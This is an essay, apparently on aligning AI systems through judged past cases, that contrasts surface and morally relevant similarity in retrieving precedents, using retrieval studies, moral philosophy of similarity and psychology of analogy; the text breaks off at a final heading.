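# Surface similarity and morally relevant similarity in retrieving stored cases

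## How a stored case is used to decide a new prompt

Case-based reasoning means settling a new problem by looking up earlier problems and what people decided about them. Common-law judges reason this way when they follow precedent. Theologians and lawyers known as casuists did too, arguing from the circumstances of particular cases in the 14th to 17th centuries. Since 2023, a few research groups have proposed steering AI systems in the same way. People judge a collection of described situations, and the system consults that collection when a user asks for something that written rules don't clearly cover. Finding the right earlier situations is the hard part, because any two requests resemble each other in countless ways, most of which have no bearing on whether the system should help.

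Suppose the collection holds the following stored case, meaning a described situation together with the verdict people gave on it. Call it S.

> **S:** "My mother has dementia. May I open her email to find and pay her electricity bill?" Verdict: help.

Now two new prompts arrive.

> **N:** "My mother has a broken leg. May I open her email to find out who she is seeing?"
>
> **F:** "My neighbour is in a coma. May I look through the papers in his flat to pay his rent?"

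N looks like S. Both concern a mother in poor health, her email account and a child who wants to open it. But a broken leg leaves the mother in N able to run her own affairs and to answer a direct question, and what her child wants is a look at her private life. The reasons for helping in S are gone. F looks like something else entirely, with its neighbour, coma, flat and rent, and yet nearly the same reasons decide it: the owner cannot act, a payment is due, and paying it serves the owner. (Only nearly, because a neighbour has a weaker claim to step in than a son or daughter does.)

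Surface similarity is likeness in topic, wording, characters and setting, and S and N have a lot of it. Morally relevant similarity is likeness in the features that count for or against the verdict, and in those features S is closer to F than to N. A pair like S and N, similar on the surface but different in the features that decide the verdict, is a near disanalogy. S and F are a far analogy because they share those deciding features despite looking unrelated. A system that relied on surface similarity alone would apply the verdict on S to N, and might never retrieve S when given F.

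### From a list of candidates to a verdict

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) set out a full procedure for deciding new cases from old ones, and they published a revised study of it in 2025. They argue that short written rules leave people to interpret words like "toxic" for themselves, while rules long enough to prevent this become unwieldy. One leaked set of Facebook's moderation manuals ran to more than 1,400 pages. Case law grounding uses past decisions instead. Retrieval picks a short list of stored cases, selection settles which of them apply, and the verdicts on those cases determine the decision.

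Retrieval uses embeddings to calculate how close two texts are. An embedding is a vector, a list of usually many hundreds of numbers, that a trained model produces to represent a text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for embeddings *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Its maximum is 1, when both vectors point in the same direction. For example, with two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. Chen and Zhang used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI, ranked the stored cases by cosine similarity to the new one, and kept the nearest ones (15 in the 2025 set-up).

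Chen and Zhang used distance between embeddings as a stand-in for relevance because an online forum has nothing like the expert-made indexes that lawyers use to sort decisions by jurisdiction, kind of evidence and point of law. They acknowledged that an embedding represents everything in the text at once, so a past case may rank high because it mentions the same name or place, and a relevant one may rank low because its incidental details differ. They outlined a remedy in which the user supplies contrasting examples of one aspect (for S, say, an owner who can manage her affairs and one who can't) and the system compares cases along that aspect only, but the prototype in their 2023 experiments used plain cosine similarity.

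A relevance judge, either a person or a language model, goes through the retrieved cases and marks each one "precedent" or "doesn't apply" to the new case. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case that supports a similar decision because its circumstances are substantially similar. A case doesn't apply if some critical aspect differs, so that the argument for the old decision doesn't hold for the new case. The two cases may still deserve the same verdict, for different reasons. Other designs also use language models to judge relevance. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), for example, each past case has a language-model agent that decides whether the case is relevant, using a list of the new case's factors. Factors are recurring kinds of fact that favour one verdict or its opposite.

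On these definitions, a good judge rejects S when the prompt is N. Chen and Zhang gave their language model looser instructions. They describe a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", and N has many similarities to S. The instructions also show the model the old verdict before asking whether the case is relevant. The model might then pick cases whose verdicts it already agrees with, or shift its own verdict towards the ones it is shown. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift in close-call refund and claim requests.

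In the last step, Chen and Zhang make the selected precedents binding. The system counts their verdicts and adopts the most common one, without exercising any judgement. Anyone who objects to the outcome can point to the precedent that shouldn't have been included, which is a practical advantage over a free-form justification. If the count is tied, the precedent nearest to the new case by embedding distance breaks the tie. If the judge has selected no precedents, the system treats the whole retrieved list as tied, so the nearest case decides the verdict.

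Suppose this fallback is applied to N, where S is the nearest stored case, and a careful judge rejects S along with everything else on the list. The rule then selects the nearest case, which is S, and the verdict is "help", even though the judge spotted the near disanalogy. Such a rule is somewhat defensible in an experiment that needs an answer to every item. A deployed assistant would do better to treat an empty selection as a sign that the collection contains no useful case, and pass the prompt to written rules or to people.

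### How well it worked

In the 2023 study, Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on 48 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and on 48 comments that moderators of various Reddit communities had either kept or removed. They deliberately chose hard cases. Copying the verdict of the nearest stored cases, without anyone selecting among them, got no more than half right. A total of 156 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged the cases, some using the community's written guidelines and others using a list of retrieved cases. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged them under both conditions. The scores are the share of verdicts that matched the community's own.

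| Question | Who decided | With written rules | With past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the poster in the wrong? | People | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Was the poster in the wrong? | Language model | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Keep or remove the comment? | People | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Keep or remove the comment? | Language model | 70.8% | 93.8% |

People's gain on the moral question was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.063), but their gain on moderation was (p ≈ 0.027). The language model's gains appear much larger, with 42 of 48 cases right instead of 30 on the personal conflicts and 45 of 48 instead of 34 on the comments, but these figures come from a single run of a single model. Chen and Zhang suspect that the model was trained on text from these forums, although they don't expect that text to have included the verdicts.

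In the same study, the workers who saw retrieved cases also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. These free verdicts matched the community's only 53.7% of the time on the personal conflicts and 47.9% on the comments, well below the scores in the table. So showing people similar cases helped little or not at all, and most of the benefit came from holding them to the cases they had picked. The gap is also partial evidence against the worry that a judge merely selects whatever agrees with a prior opinion. If the workers had done that consistently, their free verdicts would have matched the ones bound to precedent.

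Chen and Zhang also measured how much the workers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. For verdicts, the median kappa was slightly negative on both tasks when workers used written rules (−0.132 and −0.105). With past cases, it rose to 0.131 on the personal conflicts and 0.328 on the comments. But agreement on which retrieved cases counted as precedents was just below zero (−0.042 and −0.067). Part of this difference is arithmetic, because each worker makes many more choices about precedents than about verdicts. The finding is still awkward for a method whose appeal is that people should find it easier to agree on whether two cases are alike than on whether something is wrong.

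For the 2025 version, Chen and Zhang worked with five groups, with 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. Three of the groups were Reddit communities, which again decided whether to keep or remove comments. The other two rated how toxic a post was from 1 to 5, and the researchers sorted people between them by asking whether they had seen toxic posts or been a target of them. In four of the five groups, case law grounding was more accurate than written rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did.

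The fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, showed no such gain. In the 2025 study its task was comment moderation, like that of the other two communities, and did not involve the posters' conflicts, so the result does not show a failure on moral questions. The four successes likewise concern which comments a forum tolerates and what a group of readers finds toxic. For verdicts on a described moral situation, which S, N and F call for, the evidence from this line of work is still the 2023 experiment. Its result was suggestive for people and large for a model that is now several generations old.

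### What the list has to contain

Chen and Zhang compare their 2025 scores with two reference lines. The "knn" line (short for *k* nearest neighbours) is the accuracy of taking the most common verdict on the retrieved list, with no selection. The "oracle" line is the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a stored case with the right verdict whenever the list includes one. A relevance judge adds nothing if it scores no higher than the knn line, and it cannot score above the oracle line while it is limited to the list.

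With short lists the oracle itself was often wrong, because the list held no case with the right verdict. A hard case is typically one whose closest neighbours in wording have the opposite verdict, and these neighbours fill the first few places in the list. If one neighbour in five has the right verdict, and the neighbours vary independently, a list of three misses it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a list of fifteen misses it less than 4% of the time. Real neighbours cluster, so the true miss rates will be higher. Longer lists did help in Chen and Zhang's tests, but they gave the judge more cases to reject.

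The oracle is also lenient, because it counts a success whenever a retrieved case has the right verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a case can have the right one by luck. For prompt N, a stored refusal to help someone guess an ex-partner's password would count as a success, which seems reasonable. A stored refusal to write a phishing message would count too, though it shares little with N besides email. A high oracle line therefore shows that the retrieved lists often included a case with the correct verdict, but not that they included a good reason for it.

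### Building the collection around the facts that matter

Chen and Zhang could take their verdicts from communities that had been moderating and arguing for years. Nobody has a comparable archive of judged requests to a chatbot, and *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make one. The method starts with a small set of seed cases. The trial on legal advice used 33, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In six online workshops in August 2023, the researchers showed 20 legal experts seed cases alongside five styles of answer (a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question) and asked what would make one style more appropriate than another. A language model then writes variants of each seed, guided by the considerations that came up in the workshops, which the researchers call key dimensions.

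In one seed, someone who runs a company making free mobile games asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company carries advertisements and sells user data, which it discloses in its terms of service. The experts named several things that would affect how an AI system should respond, including the states in which the company operates, whether minors play the games, and what the advertising firms do with data. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the seed and the last of these dimensions and asked for three versions. In one, the advertising firms collect no data; in another, they collect data but keep it to themselves; and in the third, they collect it and share it with the company.

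These variants are deliberately constructed near disanalogies, or at least candidates. The business and the question stay essentially the same, GPT-4 has lightly reworded the rest, and the legally relevant fact takes up about a sentence. A new prompt from a games company would probably be close to all three in an embedding space, and the distances would do little to favour the right one. The relevance judge would have to check the facts about advertisers. But a collection built like this also contains the contrasts that a judge needs. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains the logic using age. If people's verdicts change when a minor in the story becomes an adult and nothing else changes, then age must be what matters. In the running example, the equivalent would be a copy of S in which the mother is well, stored with its own verdict. A system that retrieved both S and this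 copy for prompt N would at least have the right contrast to work from.

Feng and colleagues leave it to the public to judge whether the three games variants call for different answers. Crowd workers rate each style of answer for appropriateness and possible harm on scales from 1 to 5, so a "verdict" here is a set of ratings rather than a yes or no. The paper describes the method but gives no ratings for the games cases. The experts' judgment is good evidence that a dimension can matter, but weaker evidence that it matters in this case or that non-lawyers would agree.

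Caputo raises a related objection. Any case is like and unlike any other in indefinitely many respects, a point that goes back to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and the procedure's only basis for counting some respects and not others is that a group of experts chose them. If none of the experts thought of a consideration, the collection has no variants that differ in it. Caputo would rather have a model vary cases freely and let public deliberation sort out which differences matter. The objection is partly fair, but the crowd workers in Feng and colleagues' design can already edit cases and change the dimension. Free variation also has a problem that Caputo acknowledges in another form. Examples cannot practicably cover most of the possible cases, so somebody has to guess which differences are important.

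Retrieval is the least detailed part of this project. The University of Washington team's project page lists choosing stored cases for an unseen prompt as future work, and Feng and colleagues accept that some new queries will have no closely related precedent. They propose adding such queries to the collection as new cases and having people judge them. This is more sensible than defaulting to the nearest neighbour, provided the system can recognise when it has no morally relevant precedent. A collection containing S does have one for F, but a search by topic would miss it.

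### Matching on a description of the context

The moral graph stores values instead of verdicts. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what an AI system should pay attention to when answering difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews produced written descriptions of values. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in a given context, described by a short string of text such as "When advising someone in distress". The graph records these judgements as links from one value to another, each tagged with its context.

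For a new prompt, a language model reads the conversation and writes context strings for it. The system matches these to the strings already on the graph's links and retrieves the value that ranks highest for the matching context. Klingefjord and colleagues do not specify a measure for the match between strings. They illustrate the process with a single conversation, between one of the researchers and GPT-4, about a child who refuses prescribed medication. This example shows that the mechanism runs, but not how often it finds the right context.

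Short strings have the advantage that they can remove surface details before cases are compared. If the model described both S and F as "when someone must handle the affairs of a person who can't", the mother, the neighbour, the email and the flat would all be gone, and the far analogy would become a near-exact match. But the model could as easily write "when someone wants access to a relative's email", which fits S and N perfectly but not F. Choosing between these strings is the same choice that a relevance judge makes about a retrieved case, except that the model makes it before it has seen anything to compare.

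## What makes a similarity between two cases morally relevant

Both context strings, the one about handling a person's affairs and the one about access to a relative's email, are true of S, and nothing in its text makes either the right description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) argued in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* that this is a problem with similarity in general. (The essay was first published in English in 1970 as "Seven Strictures on Similarity".) In his view, calling two things similar says nothing until somebody names the respect in which they are alike.

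If similarity requires only one shared property, everything is similar to everything else, and if it requires sharing every property, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't make some pairs more similar than others either, Goodman argues, because if a property is the class of things that have it, every pair shares the same number. In a universe that contains only S, N and F, there are seven such classes: three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. S and N both belong to {S, N} and {S, N, F}, and S and F both belong to {S, F} and {S, N, F}. Each pair shares exactly two properties. With *n* things there are 2ⁿ − 1 classes, and any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

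One can object that most of these classes aren't properties in any ordinary sense. Being either S or F is not a feature of a request for help. If only genuine features count, such as involving an email account, the totals do differ, but most ways of counting would wrongly favour N over F. Goodman considers weighting the shared properties by importance, but finds that importance varies with the person and the purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice a suitcase's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going and whose it is, so they would group the suitcases differently.

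Naming the respect in which two cases are similar solves the problem, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. "S and F are similar in that the owner cannot act" means only that the owner cannot act in S and cannot act in F. Whether this similarity is morally relevant depends on a further claim, that an owner's inability to act matters here.

Another of Goodman's examples applies to groups of cases. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Similarly, every pair of past cases in a cluster can share a reason even though no single reason is common to the whole cluster.

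### What the demand to treat like cases alike settles

Ethics places one formal demand on comparisons: like cases must get like verdicts. Philosophers often state this through supervenience, the thesis that two acts or situations cannot differ ethically without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act could not be right if it matched this one perfectly, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences.

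The thesis has a weak form, which compares cases only within a single possible world (one complete way things might have been), and a strong form, which also compares them across worlds. Only the strong form covers comparisons between a real event and an invented one, so anyone who reasons from invented cases needs it. The British philosopher R. M. Hare, who first discussed the phenomenon systematically in 1952, took it to be the weak form. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* treats this as a well-established mistake.

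Neither form identifies the features that matter. Supervenience states that verdicts and other facts vary together, but doesn't explain why. Let *R* be the set of features relevant to some question. The demand is that two cases which agree on everything in *R* must get the same verdict. If *R* contains every feature there is, no two real cases agree on all of it, so any set of verdicts passes. If *R* is empty, all cases must get the same verdict. The demand is useful only when someone specifies an *R* between these extremes. Someone who would help with the electricity bill in S but refuse to help with a gas bill can point to the difference between gas and electricity, and the demand alone doesn't rule that difference out as relevant. A relevant difference permits different verdicts but doesn't require them.

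Hare's version of the demand is universalizability, which requires whoever makes a moral judgement to be ready to make the same judgement about any case with the same universal features. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, the mere fact that one person is Anna and the other is Ben can't justify treating them differently, though any general feature that distinguishes them might. A universal rule doesn't have to be broad. Hare pointed out that "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth", only more specific. By that standard, "Help anyone whose mother owes money for electricity" is also universal.

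Hare hoped the demand would rule out more judgments if people imagined themselves on the receiving end. Suppose A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says that A ought to go to prison, B is committed to a principle under which C ought to imprison B, and B is unlikely to accept that. B could invent a difference between the cases, such as A's debt being older, but would then have to be willing to go to prison if B's debt were the older one.

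This test does constrain made-up distinctions, but a fanatic who thinks that all debtors deserve a hard time can pass it by accepting prison for himself. Hare's later work tried to fix this by giving equal weight to everybody's preferences, which makes the theory a form of utilitarianism. The relevant features are then those that affect the satisfaction of preferences. Many readers found it implausible that merely prescribing universally could commit anyone to such a specific ethics. If they are right, the account of relevance comes from the utilitarianism and not from the demand for consistency.

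Supervenience also makes it easy to produce a rule by describing S in complete detail and attaching the verdict. The rule is a true generalisation, because any case exactly like S must get the same verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on all sides generally decline to call such a rule a principle, because it is full of potentially irrelevant information and explains nothing. It would also be useless as a guide, because no second case would ever match it.

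### Relevant to a question and a verdict

Moral relevance always depends on the particular question. For a given question, two cases are similar in a morally relevant way to the extent that the same features count in both and count the same way.

The mother's dementia is relevant to whether her child may open her email, but not to how polite the reply should be. The child's evident distress might be a reason for a gentler tone without affecting whether opening the account is all right. So S can be a good precedent for one question about a new prompt and worthless for another. Relevance also depends on the possible verdicts. The country the mother lives in probably makes no difference between "help" and "refuse", but it could make a large difference if the choice is between general advice and specific legal advice, as it was for the experts in the *Case Repositories* workshops.

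Surface similarity and morally relevant similarity can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table compares S with four other prompts on the question of whether to help.

| | Deciding features agree with S | Deciding features differ from S |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks like S** | Plain match: "My father has dementia. May I open his email to pay his gas bill?" | Near disanalogy: N (the broken leg and the mother's private life) |
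| **Looks unlike S** | Far analogy: F (the neighbour in a coma and his rent) | Unrelated: "May I tell my friend that his novel bored me?" |

A method that compared only surface features would get the plain match and the unrelated prompt right, so a test made up of such cases can't distinguish a method that tracks reasons from one that tracks topics. Both kinds of similarity also come in degrees, and F and its neighbour sit slightly towards the right-hand column.

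Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine relief relies on a far analogy. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a new suit, but many of the same people think it acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could have fed a starving child abroad. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, observes that the two situations are alike only with respect to a duty to help people in need. Sharing ten or a thousand other features with no moral bearing would not make it more reasonable to apply the verdict on one to the other.

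We can't fill in the table without first deciding which features count morally. People who resist Singer's conclusion, for example, would put the starving child in the right-hand column rather than the far-analogy cell, because they think that distance matters, or that it matters whether others could help instead.

### The circularity objection

This dependence gives rise to a standard complaint about reasoning from cases, which goes as follows.

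1. A past case can guide a new decision only if the two agree in their relevant features.
2. Cases don't come with their relevant features marked.
3. To hold that a feature is relevant in both cases is to accept something general, and that is a principle.
4. The point of turning to cases was to do without principles.

Therefore cases can't guide decisions on their own.

The first premise follows from what a precedent is. The second is Goodman's point, and if anything it is too weak. Paulo notes that one needs some idea of what is morally relevant even to describe a situation as a case. The text of S mentions dementia and a bill but leaves out the mother's age, her town and the make of her computer, so whoever wrote it had already made some judgments about what was relevant.

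Arras, in *Principles and Particularity*, shows the same thing happening in early bioethics, where case studies seldom ran beyond a few paragraphs and doctors, nurses and social workers usually decided what went into them. In his example, a Mr Jones has HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and keeps leaving his hospital room to wander the corridors. Described this way, the case is a conflict between a patient's liberty and other people's safety. Arras says readers of such summaries usually learned very little about patients' understanding of their disease, their family and social background, or their earlier dealings with medicine. If one of those facts should have decided the case, careful comparison with other summaries would not reveal it.

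That leaves the third and fourth premises as targets.

Casuists dispute the third. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who helped to revive casuistry with their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, start from paradigm cases, where the right answer is clear, and work outwards to doubtful ones by comparing the circumstances. On this view, a person can see that dementia matters in S without holding any principle about dementia, much as a speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. But defenders of moral principles also use this comparison, because grammar has rules whether or not speakers can state them.

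A harder problem for casuistry is choosing the paradigm. Paulo discusses the real case of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed, snow-blind and close to death, at a family's door in occupied Norway. If the Nazis had found him, they would have murdered the family. Handing him over is wrong if the paradigm is "help those who are in danger", but might be right if it is "protect your family". Each paradigm has its own short list of relevant features, but neither determines which paradigm applies, so a casuist would need many lists and would have to choose a paradigm before using any of them.

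#### Testing a feature with a second case

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar propose a procedure, moral consistency reasoning, for dealing with conflicting verdicts. They offer it both as a description of what people do and as advice. Paulo sets it out in five steps, using Singer's pair of cases.

1. Intuition delivers quick responses: there is a duty to save the drowning child, and no duty to feed the starving one.
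2. Slower reasoning notices that the cases seem alike while the responses differ, and proposes a difference that might justify this, such as distance.
3. The proposal goes back to intuition. If distance by itself seems not to matter, the clash becomes uncomfortable and the person wants to resolve it.
4. The person either gives up the less tenable response or proposes another difference, for instance that only one passer-by can save the drowning child while many people could feed the starving one.
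5. A new case tests that proposal. Singer put other people around the pond, all doing nothing. If the duty to rescue is just as strong, the number of possible helpers isn't what matters, and the process starts again.

Something like this happened in the Baalsrud story. The mother of the family first said it would be madness not to surrender Baalsrud. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She and the others were repelled by the idea of sacrificing Marius, could find no relevant difference between the two young men, and decided to help Baalsrud.

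This answers the circularity objection better than an appeal to perception does. It doesn't start from a principle about distance. Someone proposes distance as a relevant feature, and people's responses to particular cases determine whether it is kept. Caputo's example of changing only a character's age follows the same logic. A list of relevant features built this way would record the proposals that have survived so far, and the next pair of cases could give reason to revise it.

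Still, the procedure depends more on people's intuitions than it seems to. Campbell admits that the mother could have restored consistency the other way, by saying that a family in Oslo would have to give up Marius too. Consistency requires changing one of the two verdicts, but people have only a feeling about which is less tenable to decide between them. Paulo adds that the family thought of Baalsrud as one of their own, a fellow Norwegian, and that people with a narrower view of who belonged to their group might have felt no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites evidence that intuitions about imagined cases also shift with arbitrary factors, such as the order in which people read the scenarios, and that this happens to professional philosophers too. The procedure identifies the features that certain people respond to. Their response is evidence that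 those features are morally relevant, but it can't be all that makes them so.

It also needs a second case. Moral problems mostly arise one at a time, so the reasoner has to remember or invent a comparison. Paulo points out that this already takes an independent understanding of which features make cases relevantly alike. For some problems, no comparison is useful. Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied Paris had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. His difficulty was that he could serve only one of two good causes, not that he had conflicting responses to two similar cases.

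#### Letting principles back in

Paulo's own proposal, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, in effect gives up the fourth premise. It borrows the structure of a common-law judgment: a description of the case, a question, the reasoning, a ruling, and a result that follows from it. The ruling, rather than the bare result, guides later decisions, as a tentative rule tied to the circumstances in which it arose. As rulings accumulate, more new cases fall directly under one of them and fewer require analogy. When a ruling covers a new case but seems wrong for it, the reasoner may "distinguish" the new case, under two constraints that Paulo takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old rule plus a further condition, and it must still justify the original result.

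Suppose the ruling in S was "A child may open the email of a mother who is unwell." That ruling also covers N, where the mother has a broken leg. Adding "and who cannot manage her own affairs" excludes N and still justifies helping in S, so it meets both constraints. But so does adding "and who has a condition that affects her memory", which would exclude a mother in a coma. Raz's constraints eliminate many bad rules but don't determine which of the remaining ones to adopt, and Paulo accepts that they don't resolve a dilemma by themselves. Analogies are supposed to suggest candidate rules, and consistency reasoning is supposed to test them. Under this proposal, a list of features grows by adding conditions, and a past case is far more useful with its ruling attached than with a verdict alone.

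Mutual adjustment gives up the fourth premise more openly. Arras distinguishes one-way accounts, in which principles either determine the verdicts on cases or merely summarise them, from a dialectical account, in which principles and verdicts shape each other. Principles keep their authority over what to do, while responses to new cases fill in their content and help to set their limits. In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the best-known method of this type, people revise principles and judgements about cases against each other until they cohere. The circle in the objection is real but not vicious, since neither principles nor judgements have to be settled first. The weakness of mutual adjustment is that two groups who start from different convictions may each reach a coherent position and still disagree about what is relevant.

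The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that people can reason from cases without a general view of relevance, but cases are still useful. A principle such as "people may step in for those who can't act" doesn't settle whether a neighbour counts, or whether paying a bill is different from reading letters, and people find out what they think about such questions by judging cases. On any of the last three accounts, it is reasonable to keep a list of relevant features, provided that the people who use it expect to revise it.

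### Features that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism (the tradition that opposes giving principles a central place in morality), denies that a morally relevant feature must always count the same way. According to his holism about reasons, a fact that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If he is right, a list of relevant features is harder to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism gives the example of a funny remark. Being funny is often a reason to make a remark, but it counts against making one that would set people giggling in the middle of a eulogy.

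Holists explain the change by pointing to other facts in the situation. A receptive audience is an enabler, a fact that lets the humour count as a reason but is not itself a reason. The remark's offensiveness can be a defeater, which stops the humour from counting in favour at all rather than merely outweighing it. An unduly sombre mood may intensify the reason, and other facts may weaken it. Similarly, in S, being the woman's own child is part of why the user may step in, but in N the same closeness arguably makes the prying a worse breach of trust.

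If every feature had a constant direction and strength, one could reach a verdict by adding up *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *w* is a fixed positive or negative weight. Holism implies that there may be no fixed weights. Let *h* be 1 when the remark is funny and *o* be 1 when it is offensive, and let both be 0 otherwise. The humour then contributes something like *w* × *h* × (1 − *o*), which is *w* for a funny, inoffensive remark and zero for a funny, offensive one. Shelly Kagan used the term "additive fallacy" for the assumption that reasons simply add up. Paulo thinks careful casuists can avoid it, because they keep the circumstances of the paradigm case in view when they apply its rule.

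Opponents of holism, whom Dancy calls atomists, reply that the whole reason was that the remark was funny, inoffensive and welcome, and that this combination always counts in favour. A fixed list of such reasons would be correct, since each would always count in the same direction, but its entries would be so long that they might rarely match a new case.

The better answer accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, is one of several philosophers who argue that defeaters and enablers might themselves follow rules, as they do in the formula for humour. Kant arguably held a view of this kind, on which making someone happy counts in an act's favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replies that, if holism is true, any principles that happened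 to fit would be "cosmic accidents". That seems too strong, since whether a pattern is accidental depends on what explains it, and holism by itself doesn't settle that.

On this view a fixed list is possible, but it has to record which features modify which others. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Any of these might interact, though most presumably don't, and a collection of judged cases is an obvious place to find out which ones do.

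Dancy himself allows that some features count in a particular direction by default. Pain is one example. When a pain isn't bad, something must explain why, whereas a bad pain needs no further explanation of what makes it bad. Particularists have a strong motive for saying this. If any fact could be a reason in the right context, then the colour of the mother's front door has the same standing as her dementia, which critics call flattening the moral landscape. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that nearly every way of distinguishing default reasons from others is either implausible or too weak to prevent the flattening. They exempt only the most deflationary readings, such as one on which "pain is bad" is a useful reminder that pain has often been bad before and may well be again.

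The deflationary reading may be enough for anyone drawing up a list of morally relevant features. Each feature would have a default direction, for or against an action, which holds unless something in the case reverses or cancels it. Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything deep about the nature of reasons from such defaults, but a working list doesn't depend on the answer. Using the list does require noticing exceptions, which it may not include.

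Richard Holton's account of principles makes this last difficulty explicit. He suggests that "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then the act is wrong, where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. The verdict on S has the same unstated clause. If S also included the sentence "Before she fell ill, she made me promise never to read her email", every feature that favoured helping would still be there, but the verdict might well change. Holton concludes that some principle underlies each moral truth, but no finite set of principles covers them all. A list of relevant features could therefore be right about every case so far and still lack the feature that decides the next one.

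## Structural similarity: easier to recognise than to recall

A person can understand why S deserved its verdict and still not think of S when F comes up. Psychologists have studied this gap since around 1980, mostly with puzzles and short stories and seldom with moral verdicts. People are good at seeing that two situations work the same way when both are in front of them, but much worse at recalling an old situation because a new one works like it. A machine that looks up stored cases faces the same two tasks in selection and retrieval, so the human results suggest where it is likely to have problems.

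### Attributes, relations and causes

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner published structure-mapping, a theory of when two situations work the same way. She sorts the statements in a description into three kinds. An attribute describes a single thing, as in "the mother is ill". A first-order relation connects things, as in "the child opens the account". A higher-order relation connects whole statements, usually as causes or purposes. For example, the mother can't manage her money *because* she has dementia, and the child opens the account *in order to* pay her bill.

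An analogy pairs the parts of one situation with the parts of another so that the same relations hold in both, however different the parts are. Between S and F, the mother corresponds to the man in the coma, her email to his papers, and her electricity bill to his rent. Each part may have only one partner, and when two relations match, the things they connect must also match, in the same roles. People also prefer a connected system of relations to a handful of separate ones. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) illustrates this with Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons, because in both systems a central attraction keeps lighter bodies circling a heavier one. The sun's heat and colour are left out because they play no part in that system.

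Between S and N, nearly every object has an obvious partner, but the chain of causes and purposes breaks.

People also draw conclusions from analogies. If the familiar situation contains a further relation that belongs to the shared system, they guess that it holds in the new situation too. Applying the verdict on S to F is a guess of this sort. It can be wrong even when the mapping is perfect, because two cases can share every causal relation and still differ in one morally relevant attribute, such as somebody's age, that changes the verdict.

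### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a patient's tumour, but at the necessary strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave some people a story to read first. In it, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, summarise the results. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem without any story, and about 30% solve it after reading about the fortress. When the experimenter adds a hint that the story might help, the figure rises to about 75%. (Forbus and colleagues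 put it at 80 to 90%.)

The hint doesn't repeat the story or explain the parallel. So roughly 45% of people had stored the fortress story well enough to use it, and could work out how it applied, but didn't recall it without the hint.

The 30% figure may be too high, because people who read a story and then immediately get a puzzle might suspect that the experimenter has a reason for the order. In 1986, Spencer and Weisberg found no benefit from the story when they put a delay or a change of setting between it and the puzzle. Another worry is that the analogy is imperfect, since the general wants to protect his own soldiers whereas the doctor wants to protect the tissue around the target. Mark Keane addressed this mismatch in a replication and got much the same result.

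### What people recall and what they call a good match

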